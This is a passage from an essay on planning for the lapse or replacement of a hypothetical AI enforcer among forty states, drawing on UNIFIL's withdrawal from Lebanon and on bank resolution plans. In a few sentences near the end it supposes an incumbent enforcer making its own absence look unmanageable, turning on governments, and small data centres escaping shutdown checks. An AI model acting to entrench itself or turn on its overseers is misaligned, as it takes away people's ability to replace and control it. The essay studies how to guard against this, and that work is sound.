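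The council had therefore given 16 months' notice, and it intended the Lebanese army to take over. In January 2026 the army announced that it had cleared Hezbollah's weapons from the border area. But in March another war broke out between Israel and Hezbollah. Israel now occupies large parts of the territory that the army was supposed to secure, according to an Associated Press report in Naharnet, *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan* (2026). About 11,000 people still live in a few villages in the occupied area and depend on UNIFIL to escort the convoys that connect them with the rest of the country.

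Lebanon asked for more time. In August 2026 a limited extension had strong but not unanimous support in the council, and the American ambassador neither backed nor opposed it (Naharnet's *‘Strong support’ at UN to extend UNIFIL for limited period* (2026)). In November all 15 members reaffirmed their support for the force, but the council's president declined to comment when asked whether this meant support beyond December (Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026)).

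France has been drafting a compromise. Lebanon's prime minister, Nawaf Salam, said it would let the peacekeepers keep clearing mines, escorting aid and monitoring violations during the withdrawal, which would allow time to agree on a replacement (i24NEWS's *Lebanon PM says France preparing plan to keep UNIFIL operating beyond mandate* (2026)). Asharq Al-Awsat's *French Plan for Post-UNIFIL Lebanon Calls for Phased Withdrawal of Int’l Forces* (2026) reported that the draft would also extend the deadline for full withdrawal by six months. A version described in Alhurra's *خاص: تفاصيل مسودة الورقة الفرنسية حول مستقبل اليونيفيل* (2026) would still end the mandate on 31 December and close the mission by the end of 2027. France was reportedly still finalising the text on 3 December (*France Aims to Merge US-Israel-Lebanon Deal With UNSC Resolution 1701* (2026)).

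The withdrawal hasn't begun, so nobody can say how well it will go. But the early decision had not produced an agreed successor by late November, and more notice might not have helped. American officials have suggested a civilian force or a private contractor. Lebanon and Hezbollah reject a contractor, while Israel's ambassador to the UN said, "We trust only our own soldiers." The forty states could reach the same deadlock if they agreed to look for a successor without first agreeing on how to choose one.

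The council reopened the question a year later, even though the resolution had used the word "final". The date has held so far mainly because the United States has a veto and said in 2025 that it would not support another extension, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission ‘for a final time’*. A member that can tolerate a lapse can hold the others to an end date, but it can also use the date to extract concessions, as Russia could with the aid mandate for Syria. The states would have trouble making an end date hold without also giving a member that leverage.

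### What happened to the banks' living wills

UNIFIL's members knew when its mandate would end, but an enforcer might also fail without warning. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have required large banks to prepare for their own sudden failure with "living wills", plans for closing or restructuring the bank without wrecking the financial system.

The United States has one set of rules for the largest financial groups as a whole and another for the banks that hold insured deposits. The second requires a bank to show how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which takes over failed banks, could give depositors prompt access to their insured money, sell the bank's assets for as much as possible and limit creditors' losses. Twenty-one large banks had plans due on 1 December 2022, according to the FDIC (2023). Britain's largest banks must assess their own preparations, report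 to regulators and publish a summary. They must show that they would have enough money to absorb losses and could keep serving customers during a restructuring.

When customers lost confidence in Credit Suisse in March 2023, the bank had one of the best-prepared failure plans in the world. The Swiss authorities could have imposed a bail-in, which makes investors bear the losses by cancelling the bank's debts to them or turning those debts into shares. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) reports that the bank would have reopened with capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators require. Foreign authorities had confirmed they were ready to help.

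The Swiss didn't use the plan. They doubted that it would restore confidence, so they arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse, with government guarantees and a great deal of emergency credit. The Financial Stability Board still concluded that the international framework for such plans was sound, because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative. The Board wrote the framework, so it had a reason to judge it generously. But its argument has some force, because the Swiss regulator would have imposed the bail-in that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. The authorities therefore did not have to accept whatever UBS asked. A plan can improve the terms of a deal without being used, just as a replacement can.

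Silicon Valley Bank failed much faster than the FDIC had expected. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), the agency's model timeline put a large regional bank on alert up to 540 days before it failed and allowed up to 90 days for final preparations. The FDIC had put Silicon Valley Bank on alert 323 days before it failed. But it learned on 9 March 2023 that the bank might fail, and took it over the next day. It got two days' notice for Signature Bank. The agency had not trained all its key staff for such a failure or held enough exercises involving different divisions.

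The plans from December were little help because the FDIC had not finished its first review of them, according to an opinion piece in American Banker, *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork*. The piece suggests the agency had collected too much information. Depositors still got all their money, because the government made an exception to its usual limits and the FDIC ran the bank itself until it found a buyer 16 days later. In Britain, the Bank of England first intended to put the local subsidiary into insolvency, but instead sold it to HSBC for £1 over the weekend.

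In April 2025 the FDIC stopped requiring large banks to plan around a hypothetical failure and a temporary government-run "bridge bank", and focused on quick sales instead, according to Reg Report's *Bridge bank, hypothetical failure scenario no longer required in resolution planning* (2025). Travis Hill, then the agency's acting chairman, argued that bridge banks are generally costly because customers keep leaving after the failure. The agency also planned to remove more low-value paperwork during 2026, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026).

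An enforcer's living will should therefore be short and assume a day's notice. It might name the officers who would take command of the border sensors, and instruct the robots to stay where they are. It could also require every large data centre to shut down until a successor took over. People can check the shutdown fairly well without a superhuman system because large data centres use a lot of electricity, though they might miss a small one.

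Banks write their own living wills, but the incumbent enforcer shouldn't write its own alone, because it could make its absence look unmanageable. The plan also has to work without the incumbent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may serve both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from one. If the enforcer also ran the officers' communications, the states could lose the enforcer and their emergency plan at once.

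Working banks bought Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank, and governments had the money to help. A plan for an enforcer's failure can organise only whatever inspectors and defences the states still have.

### The risk of staying strong

The most direct way to make a lapse less dangerous is for the states to keep some ability to protect themselves. They could require people to carry out one in ten inspections without the enforcer's help. Otherwise, inspectors could lose their skills, as the Polish doctors may have done. The states could also keep trained soldiers, border defences and AI specialists.

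Almost everything on that list would also be useful to a government that wanted to break the rules:

| What the states keep | How it helps in a lapse | How it could help a rule-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | They can check data centres | They know what inspections miss |
| Border defences | They slow an invasion | They slow the enforcer's robots |
| Tanks and long-range missiles | They deter an attack | They make an attack possible |
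| AI specialists | They can repair or build an enforcer | They can build a banned system |

Suppose these preparations raise the value of a lapse from −1,000 to −100, and there is one chance in 50 of a lapse during the ten years. The preparations are then worth 900 ÷ 50 = 18 to the states on average. If they also made it easier to start a war with a value of −300 to the states, a rise of 6 percentage points in the chance of that war would cancel the gain. This calculation leaves out the cost of the army, but also the large benefit of being able to dismiss a mediocre incumbent and bargain from a better position. And if governments kept more weapons, the enforcer would have to be stronger to stop them, which would make it more dangerous if it ever turned on them.

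The states can choose the capacities that help most in a lapse and least in an attack. Inspectors are cheap and can't be used to invade. Fortifications and short-range air defences are safer to keep than tanks and missiles, though a government that feels safe behind its defences may be readier to attack. The forty states could also put some of the soldiers in a joint force under the treaty organisation. No single government could then easily use them against its neighbours, but the states would have to agree quickly on where to send them.

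AI specialists are the hardest case. The states couldn't judge a successor without them, let alone build one, but a small group of them with enough computers could start a dangerous project on the first day of a lapse. Keeping them in a shared laboratory supervised by several governments would reduce that risk but not remove it.

Southern Lebanon shows both the benefit and the drawback of parties keeping their own military capacity. Israel has its own army and Hezbollah has refused to give up its remaining weapons, so both can face UNIFIL's departure more calmly than the villagers who need its convoys. But because both were armed, UNIFIL could not stop Hezbollah's missiles or Israel's air strikes in the last two wars. An AI enforcer would be far stronger than 7,500 peacekeepers, but the states would still have to decide how much capacity to resist it each of them should keep.
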